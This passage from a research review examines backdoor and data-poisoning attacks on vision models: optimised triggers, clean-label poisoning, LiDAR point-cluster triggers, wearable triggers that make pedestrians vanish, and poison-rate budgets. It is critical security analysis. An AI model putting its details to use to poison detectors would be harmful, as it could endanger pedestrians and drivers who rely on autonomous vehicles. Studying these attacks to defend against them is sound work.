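Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) extended the idea in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*. They treat the problem as compressing a mislabelled set of trigger photographs into a few correctly labelled images, so that training on either would lead to a similar network. They match the weights, gradients or features, and repeatedly retrain their own copy of the network as they update the alterations. They report that their attack outperformed label-changing ones in difficult cases, where the backdoor must work across varied physical conditions. Correct labels therefore need not handicap an attacker who can optimise the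 images.

However, Dao and colleagues assume an attacker who has access to the training data, knows the victim's architecture and has photographs of the source class with the trigger. The victim fine-tunes a pre-trained classifier on images that each have one label. In a detector, the gradient from a street photograph sums contributions from the car, two pedestrians and a lot of background. An attacker altering only the car would have to steer that whole sum, and random cropping or rescaling could change it on every training pass.

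### Designing a trigger that resembles the target class

Instead of changing the object under the trigger, an attacker can choose a better trigger. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, argue that earlier attacks needed many images because their triggers had nothing to do with the target class. They optimise the trigger δ so that adding it to images of the target class makes a classifier even more confident of the correct label:

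δ* = the δ that minimises Σ L(f_sur(x + δ), t)

The sum runs over images x of the target class t, and f_sur is a surrogate model the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's unknown model. A trigger that makes a bird look more like a bird to the network contains features the network already uses to recognise birds. The network therefore already partly associates the trigger with the bird class, and has less to learn when it trains on a few images containing the trigger.

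Zeng and colleagues compared several attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the training set.

| Attack | Labels of poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pattern | Correct | 2.6% |
| Method of Turner and colleagues | Correct | 3.2% |
| Method of Saha and colleagues, one source class | Correct | 4.9% |
| Plain pattern | Changed | 88.1% |
| *Narcissus* | Correct | 97.4% |

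The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage. Turner and colleagues reported success on half of the classes using 75 images, three times as many as in this comparison, and Saha and colleagues designed their method for victims who retrain only part of a network. *Narcissus* also amplifies its trigger threefold at test time, though the trigger remains fainter than the other patterns in the table. Even so, the result is strong evidence that trigger design can matter more than the labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes and 50 poisoned images, *Narcissus* succeeded 85.8% of the time, while the label-changing attacks stayed below 1%.

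The attacker needs much less information than in the other methods. They can train the surrogate with only examples of the target class and some related public images, without knowing the victim's other classes. The surrogate's architecture can also differ from the victim's. Across nine combinations of three architectures, the success rate ranged from 82% to 100%.

This trigger is hard to use in a scene mainly because it is faint noise spread over the whole image. Noise over an entire street photograph would cover the pedestrians as well as the car, so the trigger would appear with both labels. The attacker must confine it to the cars, which leaves fewer pixels for the trigger. Zeng and colleagues designed a small square version for physical objects, optimised over random positions, rotations and colour shifts. Dao, Le and colleagues object that Zeng's paper gives too little detail about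 that experiment to judge how well the square works in practice.

It is also essential to test an optimised trigger on a network trained without poisoned images. The attacker designs the trigger to influence a network trained on clean data, so it may fool the victim's network without any poisoning. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, which suggests that their backdoor depends on the poisoned images. However, it isn't clear which trigger that figure refers to.

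### Pedestrians reported as cars in laser scans

Parsons and Li adapted *Narcissus* to detectors that work on LiDAR scans, in which each object appears as a cloud of points. Their trigger is a cluster of 250 extra points that starts as a random ball with a radius of one metre. They trained a surrogate on scans from one driving dataset, nuScenes, and fine-tuned it on cars from another, KITTI, which was also the victim's dataset. They then moved the points to minimise

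L_cls + L_loc + L_den

The first term rewards a confident "car" detection at the cluster, the second a box centred on it, and the third several candidate boxes nearby. The surrogate detector processes individual points, so the attacker can calculate how moving each one changes the loss. The victims' detectors first sort the points into cells, which makes that calculation difficult.

Parsons and Li inserted the trigger cluster on one car in each of 16 of the 3,260 training scans (0.5%) and left every box and label unchanged. To help the trigger survive the detectors' sampling, they copied each point four times with slight shifts, making 1,000 points. They then fine-tuned a trained checkpoint of PointPillars, a detector that sorts points into vertical columns. At test time, they placed the trigger on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists.

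A trial counted as a success if the detector no longer reported the pedestrian or cyclist and instead reported a car within three metres of the trigger's centre. Detections that overlapped a real car did not count. For comparison, the researchers repeated the whole attack, including the poisoning, with a ball of unoptimised random points. They also attacked SECOND, which sorts points into small cubes and so keeps more information about height.

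| Detector | Trigger | Pedestrians reported as cars | Cyclists reported as cars | Average | Vanished without a car (average) | Change in clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Random ball | 29% | 55% | 42% | 58% | −7.7 |
| PointPillars | Optimised | 63% | 83% | 73% | 26% | −6.1 |
| SECOND | Random ball | 47% | 66% | 56.5% | 27.5% | −6.0 |
| SECOND | Optimised | 45% | 50% | 47.5% | 27% | −5.3 |

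On PointPillars, optimising the trigger raised the average from 42% to 73%. The detector recognised almost no pedestrians or cyclists with either trigger, so optimisation mainly made it report a car where it would otherwise have reported nothing.

The results on SECOND are much weaker, even though Parsons and Li poisoned 10% of the scans, used a larger trigger and relaxed the criteria for success. They accepted a car up to five metres away, and they counted a pedestrian as missed unless a predicted box had an IoU of at least 0.6 with the true one, up from 0.5. The random ball still did better than the optimised trigger when detections with a confidence as low as 0.1 were included. At a threshold of 0.5, the optimised trigger was ahead by 25.5% to 8.0%, so optimisation did produce more confident false cars. Parsons and Li think the trigger transfers poorly because it looks dense from above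 but lacks a car's vertical structure, which SECOND can detect and PointPillars largely discards.

### How much of the 73% is a backdoor?

Parsons and Li do not report testing their trigger on an unpoisoned detector, a control that Cheng and colleagues included for their patches. This control matters more here because the attacker optimises the trigger until a clean surrogate detects a car, so the trigger might fool other unpoisoned detectors. A thousand extra points around a pedestrian could also hide the person from any detector, particularly since pedestrians return few points of their own.

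Parsons and Li varied the poison rate from 0.1%, or three scans, to 15%, along with the trigger's size and density. In most settings, more than 80% of pedestrians and cyclists went undetected. The poison rate made little difference to this, as one would expect if the trigger's points were themselves the main reason for the missed detections. The share reported as cars rose with the poison rate and levelled off at 5% to 10%, so poisoning probably contributes to the misclassification. But that share was already 73% at a poison rate of 0.5%, and the highest in any setting was 83%, so the contribution of the 16 poisoned scans remains unknown.

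The 73% is also unusually high for the sweep, where the median over all sizes and poison rates at the same point density was 33%. Success was low for balls with a radius of 0.9 metres or less, rose sharply at one metre and then declined gradually. Parsons and Li chose one metre as their default because it worked best, apparently on the same test scans. They trained each detector only once, and results seem to vary considerably between runs. In a separate comparison of trigger shapes, the ball succeeded 61% of the time at a poison rate of 2%, 12 points below the 73% despite four times as many poisoned scans.

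In that comparison, a trigger with the proportions of a car unexpectedly succeeded only 26% of the time, even though Parsons and Li had also optimised it to produce car-shaped boxes. They suggest that a ball works better because it looks the same from every direction and its points are packed closely together. A trigger can therefore resemble the target class to a detector without resembling it to a person.

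Accuracy on clean scans fell from 63.6 to 57.5 mAP. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of this loss to the short fine-tuning, because the detector trained with the random ball lost even more. But that detector was poisoned too, so the comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and poisoning. Fine-tuning a third copy on clean scans would separate the two. An owner who knew the expected accuracy would probably notice a six-point loss. Cheng and colleagues' main attacks on camera-based detectors reduced accuracy by about one point or less.

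Parsons and Li acknowledge that they tested the attack only digitally, on two victim detectors, and optimised only the points' positions, not how strongly they reflect the laser. They tested no defences. Inserting points into a finished scan avoids much of what makes a physical attack difficult. A real object returns fewer points at greater distances and blocks the laser from reaching anything behind it, but the digital trigger always adds 1,000 points and leaves the pedestrian's own points in place.

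One proposed trigger consists of chrome reflectors on a thin dark frame, which a pedestrian could wear like a backpack. The illustrated device is 0.4 metres across, has 30 reflectors, and is described as a disappearance trigger. The ball that made PointPillars report pedestrians as cars was initially two metres across.

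## Do the reported success rates survive stricter tests?

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, background patches made 51% to 94% of objects disappear, depending on the detector. In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues published a re-test of this attack, which they call "Align", on Faster R-CNN, DINO and FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors. When they scaled the trigger to the object, the attack made only about a third of objects disappear. The attack regained much of its success when the training images contained triggers of many sizes. The re-test did not include a YOLO model, although the original disappearance attack had worked best on those.

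### What should count as a disappearance?

Luo and colleagues judged their label-changing attack by the fall in mAP, which can overstate how many objects the detector misses. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack on Faster R-CNN, 44% of objects disappeared in images full of triggers, although mAP on those images was only 3.75. On FCOS, 29% of objects disappeared and mAP was 4.9. Duplicate and misplaced boxes, which also lower mAP, probably explain part of the gap. The attack also made Faster R-CNN worse on clean images, where mAP fell from 37.0 to 20.4. Luo and colleagues had seen a loss of half a point.

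The usual success rate for misclassification has a similar problem, because an attack counts as successful even if the detector also reports the object's true class. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also measured how often the detector still reported the true class. When they repeated Chan and colleagues' label-changing misclassification attack on COCO, the detectors reported the attacker's class for over 99% of triggered objects, but they still reported the true class for 76% with FCOS, 58% with DINO and 45% with Faster R-CNN. Parsons and Li had already required the true class to disappear, so their laser-scan results don't have this problem.

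That criticism hardly applies to Cheng and colleagues either, because they counted individual boxes. Dunnett and colleagues adopted their measure of disappearance. Cheng and colleagues can fairly be criticised for using a trigger of the same fixed size in training and testing, and for always placing it at the centre of the object in the test.

### One object at a time, with a trigger that fits it

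In the re-test, only one object in each test image has a trigger. A photograph with seven suitable objects becomes seven test images, so a trigger on one object can't help suppress the detection of its neighbour. The trigger is a blue square at the centre of the object. Its side is a tenth of the object's shorter side, up to 24 pixels. The re-test excludes objects that would need a trigger smaller than 4 pixels.

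This test includes objects as small as 40 pixels across, whereas Cheng and colleagues required at least 150 pixels for their 30-pixel trigger. The trigger covers at most 1% of the box, compared with up to 4% in the original test. A trial succeeds if the detector no longer reports the object's true class in a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 against the annotated box, so an object reported under the wrong class also counts as a disappearance.

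Dunnett and colleagues probably counted a missed object as a success only if the detector had found it without the trigger, though their description of the test doesn't repeat this rule. Without the rule, ordinary misses would count as successes, and the true effect would be smaller than reported. But they report a success rate of exactly 0.00% in one traffic-sign experiment, which would be very unlikely if ordinary misses counted.

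The table shows the share of objects that disappeared on COCO.

| Detector | Trained on one trigger size, tested at that size | Trained on one trigger size, tested with scaled triggers | Trained on random sizes, tested with scaled triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 61.8% | 38.2% | 61.9% |
| FCOS | 56.0% | 33.4% | 55.2% |
| DINO | 50.7% | 32.2% | 79.9% |

Scaling the trigger lowered the attack's success rate by 19 to 24 percentage points, more than a third of its original value on each detector. The drop came from the mismatch between trigger sizes in training and at test time, not from the scaled triggers being too small to work. When detectors were trained on triggers of random sizes, the attack worked about equally well in both tests (on Faster R-CNN, for example, 61.6% with fixed triggers and 61.9% with scaled ones).

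Even with a fixed trigger, Faster R-CNN lost 61.8% of objects, compared with 77.0% in the original experiment. The reason is unclear, partly because the poisoning rates may have differed. Cheng and colleagues poisoned every training image for that detector and 10% of the images for the YOLO models, while Dunnett and colleagues say only that they used the default rates of the original papers, without specifying which of these they applied. The trigger was also different. In Dunnett and colleagues' own attack on traffic signs, its colour made a modest difference, with the blue square removing 84% of signs from FCOS and four other squares removing 93% to 96%. Nobody has compared colours for background patches under this protocol, so the re-test may slightly understate what a better-chosen patch would do.

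### What random sizes cost

An attacker who can paste patches of one size can just as easily paste patches of many sizes, so the right-hand column is the fairer estimate of the threat. Using many sizes lowers accuracy on clean images. In the next table, each cell gives the share of objects that disappeared with scaled triggers, followed by mAP on clean images.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DINO |
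|---|---|---|---|
| None | –, 37.0 | –, 39.2 | –, 50.4 |
| Background patches, one size | 38.2%, 35.7 | 33.4%, 35.3 | 32.2%, 44.1 |
| Background patches, random sizes | 61.9%, 35.1 | 55.2%, 35.5 | 79.9%, 38.5 |
| Luo and colleagues, boxes shrunk to nothing | 44.4%, 20.4 | 28.7%, 37.6 | 97.9%, 41.6 |
| The same attack, boxes deleted | 39.7%, 36.6 | 35.1%, 37.3 | 97.4%, 38.0 |
| Dunnett and colleagues, training loss changed | 98.5%, 36.1 | 97.0%, 38.0 | 97.6%, 44.4 |

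On Faster R-CNN and FCOS, varying the patch size lowered mAP barely more than fixed-size patches had. On DINO, mAP fell from 50.4 to 38.5, a 12-point loss that an owner who knew DINO's normal score would notice. The correct annotations are not clearly the cause, since deleting boxes lowered DINO's mAP just as much and even the attack of Dunnett and colleagues lowered it by six points. Still, Cheng and colleagues had reported losses below one point for their disappearance attack on all four of their detectors. The re-test found losses of 1.3 to 6.3 points with fixed-size patches, so the claim that the poisoned detector looks normal has weakened along with the success rates.

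DINO's 79.9% with random sizes is the most surprising figure, because focal loss, which DINO and FCOS use, should make a patch on a wall less influential. The fixed-size results fit this expectation, since both detectors lost fewer objects than Faster R-CNN. One possible reason for DINO's high figure is that the poisoned model had become a poor detector whose boxes often scored just above the confidence threshold, where a small drop in confidence is enough to lose them. Pasting an unrelated patch on the same objects would show how much of the 79.9% depends on the trigger itself.

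With random sizes, the clean-annotation attack had a higher success rate than the attack of Luo and colleagues on two detectors (61.9% against 44.4%, and 55.2% against 28.7%) but a lower one on DINO (79.9% against 97.9%). The two higher rates are striking because the attack of Luo and colleagues changes the labels, training the detector directly on objects with a trigger and no box, while the clean-annotation attack leaves every box in place. But the comparison did not use equal amounts of poisoned data, and the poison rate is a share of images for one attack and of objects for the other. The results show that correct labels need not put the attacker at a disadvantage, but they give little evidence of how effective each attack is per poisoned image.

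### Where the trigger appears

Liu and colleagues studied size and position in more detail on DETR, in experiments where the attacker changed labels and controlled training. In one, they trained the detector to call every object a person when a 50-pixel patch appeared in the top-left corner of the image. The attack succeeded 87% of the time with the patch at 50 pixels, about 70% at 100 pixels, and less than 10% at 10 pixels. Shrinking the trigger, as distance would, therefore seems to hurt the attack more than enlarging it.

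Position mattered even more. When they moved the 50-pixel patch across the whole image in 50-pixel steps, success averaged only 5.9%. Alternating between two positions in training raised the average to between 17% and 47%, depending on the pair, but the backdoor still worked mainly near the trained positions. In their main experiments on COCO, they varied the trigger's size, position and viewing angle during training. For one of their disappearance goals, success then averaged 91% over all positions, compared with 16% for a trigger trained in a single corner.

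The corner result probably does not carry over to the attack of Cheng and colleagues, who scattered their patches at random over the background. Their detectors were trained with the trigger all over the image but never on an object, so it is unclear whether the trigger works away from the object's centre. Dunnett and colleagues don't answer this for background patches, because they also kept to the centre on COCO, considering random placement impractical in such crowded images.

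Their traffic-sign experiments give a hint about trigger position, though the attacks changed labels. They trained some detectors with the trigger at set positions on the sign and others with it anywhere inside the sign's box, then tested each with the same kind of placement. For the attack that deletes boxes, success fell from 59% to 28% on FCOS and from 65% to 17% on YOLOv5 when the position varied, but only from 94% to 87% on DINO. Matching the training to the test therefore didn't solve the problem of position as it had for size. A trigger that always sits in the same part of a sign may be easier to learn.

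### Is poisoning alone unreliable?

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to interfere with training to make objects disappear, and that "data poisoning alone is not enough". Their main evidence is that raising the poison rate didn't make the existing attacks effective. Higher rates modestly improved the attack of Luo and colleagues but badly reduced clean accuracy, and the attack didn't match Dunnett and colleagues' own method in any setting.

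None of those tests included the clean-annotation attack. They all used traffic signs, and Dunnett and colleagues left background patches out of the traffic-sign experiments because image and object sizes vary so much in that dataset that they would have had to recalculate the fixed number of patches per image. The poison-rate evidence therefore covers only label-changing attacks. For background patches, the conclusion depends on the COCO results, which used one poison rate per detector.

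Their own results also contain a counterexample. On traffic signs, deleting the boxes of triggered objects made DINO miss 94.4% of signs and lowered its clean mAP from 59.3 to 56.3. Their method, which changes the training loss, made it miss 97.8% but lowered clean mAP to 53.2. Poisoned data alone was thus nearly as effective and reduced clean mAP less. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the success of poisoning varies widely between detectors and that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can't count on it.

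The method of Dunnett and colleagues adds a penalty to the loss for every prediction that overlaps a triggered object:

P = Σ −ln(1 − σ(z − τ))

Here z is the logit for the object's true class, τ is a threshold, and σ turns a logit into a confidence. In the invented detector from the earlier sections, a pedestrian has a logit of +3. With τ at zero, the penalty is about 3.05, and its gradient of 0.95 pushes the logit down. A background patch on a bare wall, with a logit of −4, produces a gradient of only 0.018, which acts on the wall's score. The penalty works directly on a recognisable object with a trigger on it, a combination that the background attack never shows the network.

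This predictably works better, but it involves a different threat, because a data supplier can't add a term to the customer's loss function. An attacker who can do that doesn't need the annotations to be correct. The 97% to 98% success rates that Dunnett and colleagues achieved on COCO therefore shouldn't be used to judge whether poisoned images are dangerous.

The danger of a 62% success rate would depend on how the misses are spread across frames. If a camera saw a pedestrian in ten frames and each miss were independent, the detector would miss the person in all ten less than 1% of the time. But successive frames look much alike, so misses probably come in runs, and some pedestrians might be missed in every frame and others in none. Neither the original experiments nor the re-test measured background patches on video.

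### New scenes

Cheng and colleagues' backdoors also worked in the BDD100K driving scenes, with success rates of 97.5% for disappearance and 91.2% for generation. If the detector had only memorised which patches went with which COCO backgrounds, these rates should have fallen sharply.

But the test changed the scenes and apparently nothing else. If the trigger kept its training size, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' other experiments, the test left out the change that cut the attack's success by a third in the re-test. They also don't give the poison rate of the detector they transferred, so it is unclear whether to compare its 97.5% with the 93.5% of their main YOLOv3 experiment, which would make it a gain, or with the 99.5% they reached by poisoning every image, which would make it a small loss. Nor do they report results for a clean detector on the driving scenes, which would have shown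 how many objects the patch hides there without a backdoor.

No one has re-tested the generation result in a comparable way. Dunnett and colleagues did not test generation attacks, reasoning that existing methods already perform well, so the figures of 92% to 99% on COCO still come from a single group. These figures may hold up better, because the attack pastes its triggers on objects of many sizes and still succeeded 86% of the time with a 10-pixel patch. But that patch was the same size in training and testing, so sensitivity to a change of size remains untested here too.

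### Real objects in front of a camera

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive physical study, *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. They placed real trigger objects in traffic-sign and vehicle scenes and filmed them from moving cars and drones. The usual way of planting a backdoor, pasting triggers digitally into training images, did not produce effective attacks in these videos, although it works on image classifiers.

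Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) came to a similar view in *Detector Collapse*. They found that triggers with a fixed appearance had low success in real-world scenes, and they name Cheng's and Luo's patches as examples. They attribute the low success to changes in distance and angle, and instead use natural objects, such as a basketball, as triggers. Their attack alters no labels, but it is not a clean-annotation attack in the sense used here, because the attacker controls the training process and rewrites the loss.

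Luo and colleagues had reported success with a printed patch, which they stuck on objects such as scissors and a mobile phone and filmed with an iPhone. In the frames they showed, the detector missed the objects with the patch and found the others. These frames are examples, and they come without a success rate. Someone filming at close range can also keep the patch at a size that suits the attack, so the frames don't contradict the failures that Doan and colleagues saw from moving vehicles.

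Doan and colleagues also developed a method called MORPHING, which they describe as remarkably successful with physical triggers. Their project page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, shows stop signs, give-way signs and speed limits that the detector fails to report. Dunnett and colleagues adapted MORPHING to hide signs of every class in their traffic-sign experiments. They trained with digital triggers and tested on both digital triggers and real signs with physical ones. The table gives the share of signs that disappeared, digital first and physical second.

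| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes deleted | 59%, 15% | 4%, 1% | 94%, 70% | 65%, 36% |
| MORPHING, adapted | 13%, 15% | 13%, 8% | 64%, 55% | 54%, 51% |
| Dunnett and colleagues | 94%, 60% | 95%, 62% | 98%, 85% | 93%, 66% |

The first row confirms the gap that Doan and colleagues described. On FCOS, the attack's success rate fell by three quarters when real triggers replaced digital ones. Even when the attacker controlled training, the success rate fell by 13 to 34 points. MORPHING's success rate fell little between the two tests, which supports the claim that it prepares a detector for physical triggers, but on FCOS and Faster R-CNN its digital success rate was already very low. The adaptation may partly explain those low rates.

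According to Doan and colleagues, MORPHING can also plant triggers with "clean label annotations", but it is doubtful that this meets the strict definition. Dunnett and colleagues describe the method as inserting extra objects into empty parts of a scene. Without a box for the inserted object, the annotation is wrong, and adding one means editing the annotation file. If the clean-label version works the same way, it belongs with the attacks that change annotations.

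Several groups have settled on varying the trigger in training as a remedy. Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, had already criticised earlier attacks for working only in digital tests, and they fitted the trigger's size to each object to imitate distance. They also trained the detector on the physical disturbances that made the trigger hardest to recognise, which again requires control of training. A data supplier could copy only the resizing, which is much the same step that restored the background attack in the re-test.

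Clothing has done better than patches. The *TransCAB* shirt worked on video, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) reports disappearance rates at or near 100% in most of its real-world videos, with T-shirts and hats as triggers. It too found two-stage detectors harder to poison through data alone than one-stage detectors. A shirt is large, and photographs of people wearing it naturally show it at many distances and angles. But to learn to miss the wearer, a detector would normally have to train on pictures of wearers without boxes. *TransCAB* supplied such pictures by hiding them in larger images. Background patches don't need this trick, but so far their success has been measured only in digital tests.

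## Do these attacks need more poisoned images than attacks that change labels?

Research on image classifiers suggests that attacks that keep the labels correct need more poisoned images. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, they need a higher poison rate and still succeed less often. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on finding backdoors in vision-language models, also calls clean-label attacks generally weaker. The usual reason, given in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025), is that the attacker can add the trigger only to examples from the target class, whose contents already fit the label.

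Poison rates can exaggerate how many more poisoned examples an attack needs when it keeps labels correct. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) compared the two kinds of attack on CovType, a large dataset in table form. For one network, the attack that changed labels needed 37 poisoned examples and the attack that kept them correct needed 121, about three times as many. The corresponding poison rates were 0.01% and almost 2%, which differ by a factor of about 200, because the first is a share of the whole dataset and the second is a share of the target class, which has only 6,075 examples.

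Some clean-label attacks on classifiers need no more poisoned images than attacks that change labels. The optimised trigger of Zeng and colleagues beat a label-changing attack when each used 25 poisoned images. *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024), which uses a backdoor to find out whether someone trained a model on particular data, raised the success of clean-label attacks on one CIFAR-10 classifier from 7% to 82% at a poison rate of 0.1%. The label-changing attacks succeeded less often, possibly because a network can't learn an arbitrary trigger from so few examples, even with false labels.

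Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, explain such results by the trigger's effect on a clean classifier. A positive trigger moves the classifier's prediction towards the target class, a negative one moves it away, and a neutral one, such as a chequerboard in the corner, has no effect. Most earlier attacks used neutral triggers, so the network had to learn the whole link between trigger and target class from the poisoned images. With a positive trigger it has less to learn, and Huang and colleagues report high success whether or not the labels are correct.

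The patches that Cheng and colleagues pasted into photographs are neutral in this sense, which could mean that they need many poisoned images. Published results on detectors don't show that attacks generally need more poisoned images when the annotations stay correct, but few of these results can be compared directly.

### What a poison rate counts

A detector's training image can have many labels and triggers, while a classifier's has one label and usually one trigger. A detector's poisoning rate can therefore count images, objects or triggers.

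Cheng and colleagues measure the poisoning rate by the number of images altered. A rate of 5% on COCO means about 5,900 altered images and, at five patches per image, about 29,500 triggers. Chan and colleagues also measure the rate by images, but their misclassification attack puts a trigger on every object of another class, and their disappearance attack puts one on every person. The number of triggers in their attacks depends on how many of these objects the chosen images contain.

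Luo and colleagues count objects. With about seven objects per image, COCO has some 826,000, so their rate of 5% means about 41,000 objects with a trigger. These are spread over many images. If the attacker picks objects at random, the chance that an image with seven objects contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30

An attack with a stated rate of 5% could therefore alter nearly 30% of the images, or about 35,000. The true share is somewhat lower because the number of objects per image varies, and crowded images receive several triggers each.

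When Dunnett and colleagues repeat the attacks of Chan and colleagues, they put a trigger on only one object per image, so the same poisoning rate gives fewer triggers than in the original attacks. For MORPH, Doan and colleagues' method of inserting extra objects into a scene, the poisoning rate is the probability that an empty grid cell receives an object with a trigger.

Whether to count altered images or triggers depends on the question. The number of altered images determines how likely an inspector is to come across one and how many photographs a contributor would have to submit. The number of triggers more closely reflects what the network learns from.

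### How many images the background patches need

Cheng and colleagues tested their disappearance attack at six poison rates, almost certainly on YOLOv3.

| Poison rate | Images | Triggers | Objects that disappeared | mAP on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,180 | 5,900 | 43.9% | 42.5 |
| 5% | 5,900 | 29,500 | 92.6% | 43.9 |
| 10% | 11,800 | 59,000 | 93.5% | 43.6 |
| 20% | 23,600 | 118,000 | 91.9% | 42.0 |
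| 50% | 59,000 | 295,000 | 93.1% | 43.5 |
| 100% | 118,000 | 590,000 | 99.5% | 43.4 |

The attack's success rate more than doubles between poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, then hardly changes until the attacker has altered every image. Altering 59,000 images instead of 5,900 raised it by only half a percentage point. For this detector, an attacker has little reason to go beyond 5%, but the sweep has no points between 1% and 5%, so it doesn't show how far below 5% the attack would still work well.

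The attack still partly works when 1% of the images are poisoned. The patches removed 43.9% of objects, compared with 6.6% on a clean YOLOv3, so most of the effect comes from the poisoning. But 1% of COCO is 1,180 photographs, far more than a casual contributor could slip in. The sweep did not include anything near the 50 photographs that such a person might manage.

The rise to 99.5% at the end is odd. The number of triggers alone can't explain it. In a separate experiment, one patch in every image (118,000 in all) removed 99.3% of objects, while the same number of patches in a fifth of the images removed 91.9%, and 295,000 patches in half of the images removed 93.1%. So spreading the triggers over all the images seems to help more than adding triggers. The reason is unclear, and part of the difference could be chance, since each setting apparently had only one training run.

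These findings may not carry over to Faster R-CNN and DETR, which Cheng and colleagues tested only with every image poisoned. If the attack's success on those detectors also levels off once around 5% of images are poisoned, they didn't need to poison the whole dataset.

### The rates used with changed labels

Chan and colleagues altered 10% of the images for the generation attack, 20% for disappearance and 30% for misclassification. They chose these rates, which gave the reported results, but did not present them as the smallest that work. In their further experiments the rate strongly affected success, so lower rates would presumably have weakened the attacks.

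Luo and colleagues state a poison rate of 5%. In an appendix on poison rates, Dunnett and colleagues say that Luo and colleagues originally reported 25%, but that figure does not appear in the text of the original paper. Dunnett and colleagues also say they ran earlier attacks at the rates originally reported for them. If they used 25% of objects on COCO, their rate was five times the one Luo and colleagues used, and by the calculation above they could have altered up to 87% of the images.

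Too high a poisoning rate might help explain why Faster R-CNN lost nearly 17 points of mAP on clean images in the re-test. Luo and colleagues had reported that higher rates make the attack stronger but reduce accuracy on clean images. But the rate can't be the whole explanation, because a variant that deleted the boxes instead of shrinking them to nothing lowered mAP by less than half a point, presumably at the same rate.

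Luo and colleagues judged success by mAP, so their results at different poison rates can't be compared directly with those of Cheng and colleagues to see which attack needs less poisoned data.

### Twenty photographs of a T-shirt

Image-scaling attacks use the fewest poisoned images. The main results of *TransCAB* use 20 poisoned photographs (0.14%), and Ma and colleagues also tested rates from 0.1% to 2%, or about 14 to 280 photographs, on YOLOv4. When they chose the photographs at random, the attack's success rate passed 80% at 0.14% and came close to 100% at the higher rates. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same at every rate.

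At such low numbers, the choice of photographs matters as much as how many there are. Ma and colleagues tried ten random sets of 20, including the two that gave success rates of 59% and 94%. This 35-point spread at a fixed rate is larger than the rise from 80% to nearly 100% along the curve, so the curve's exact shape means little.

Their two criteria for a good set are that the photographs show the shirt from the front and cover the scenes evenly. The first is convincing, since a photograph of someone's back contains little of the trigger. The second has weaker support, because the better set includes every scene but is still uneven, with 3, 5, 1, 7, 3 and 1 photographs from the six scenes, compared with 8, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 0 in the worse set.

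Research on classifiers also finds that an attacker can poison fewer examples by choosing them well. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) builds on earlier work that found examples contributed more to a backdoor if they had many "forgetting events", the times during training when a network stops getting an example right. The title of Kirci and Gursoy's paper refers to the same strategy for text. Cheng and colleagues did not select images this way for their background patches, so an attacker who did might need less than their 5%.

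The number also depends on the detector.

| Photographs | Chosen how | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.14%) | By the two criteria | 95.2% | 36.1% |
| 28 (0.2%) | At random | – | 74.2% |
| 28 (0.2%) | By the two criteria | 99.0% | 83.6% |
| 70 (0.5%) | At random | 98.2% | 98.3% |

CenterNet needed perhaps three times as many photographs as YOLOv4 to reach the same level. The scaling attack's photographs depend only on the input size and the resizing method, not on either detector. So although Ma and colleagues describe these results as transfer from one detector to another, the experiment shows how readily different detectors learn from the same data. This is a weaker kind of transfer than optimising images on one network and using them against another. It still helps an attacker who doesn't know which detector the victim will train, as long as the input size is right.

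### Does the surplus of background explain the difference?

Ma and colleagues needed more photographs for misclassification than for disappearance on YOLOv4 and CenterNet. Even with 70 photographs, CenterNet reported the wearer as a dining table less than 80% of the time. They attribute the difference to the surplus of background examples in one-stage detectors. A YOLOv3 network with a 416-pixel input predicts 10,647 boxes. If the person in the T-shirt fills a tenth of the picture, roughly 1,000 of these boxes are centred on the person. When the person has no annotation, all of them count as background, so one photograph gives the network many chances to learn that the shirt means "no object". When the person is annotated as a dining table, only the few boxes that closely match the annotated box become positive examples.

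By the same reasoning, Faster R-CNN's more balanced sample would explain its misclassification rate of about 93% with 20 photographs.

The argument is incomplete because most of the 1,000 boxes fit the person badly and would count as background even with a correct label. Removing the annotation changes the training target mainly for the boxes that fit well, and changing its class affects much the same boxes. In detectors that ignore near matches, removal affects somewhat more boxes than a class change does, but not hundreds of times more.

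The results of Chan and colleagues don't fit the explanation well either. On COCO, their disappearance attack on Faster R-CNN succeeded 80.0% of the time with 20% of images altered, while misclassification succeeded 62.8% of the time with 30%. A balanced sample should have favoured misclassification. On PASCAL VOC, misclassification did succeed more often, at 88.2% compared with 67.3% for disappearance. They attribute the lower misclassification rate on COCO to its many small objects, which the infected detector can't find even with a trigger. The dataset therefore seems to matter at least as much as the balance of examples.

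### Two attacks on the same lane detectors

The closest to a paired comparison is by Han and colleagues, who attacked the same four lane-detection networks with openly false annotations and with image scaling. For the false-annotation attack, they altered between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images (0.6% to 2.8%). For the scaling attack, they selected 100 photographs of left-hand bends and 100 of right-hand bends, and combined one of each to make a poisoned image. The paper reports a poisoning rate of less than 3%, which is consistent with 100 poisoned images but not 200.

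The table gives the average angle, in degrees, between the true direction of travel and the predicted one when the traffic cones are present.

| Network | False annotations, 20 images | False annotations, 100 images | Scaling, left bend read as right | Scaling, right bend read as left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 22.3 | 24.6 | 26.8 | 34.9 |
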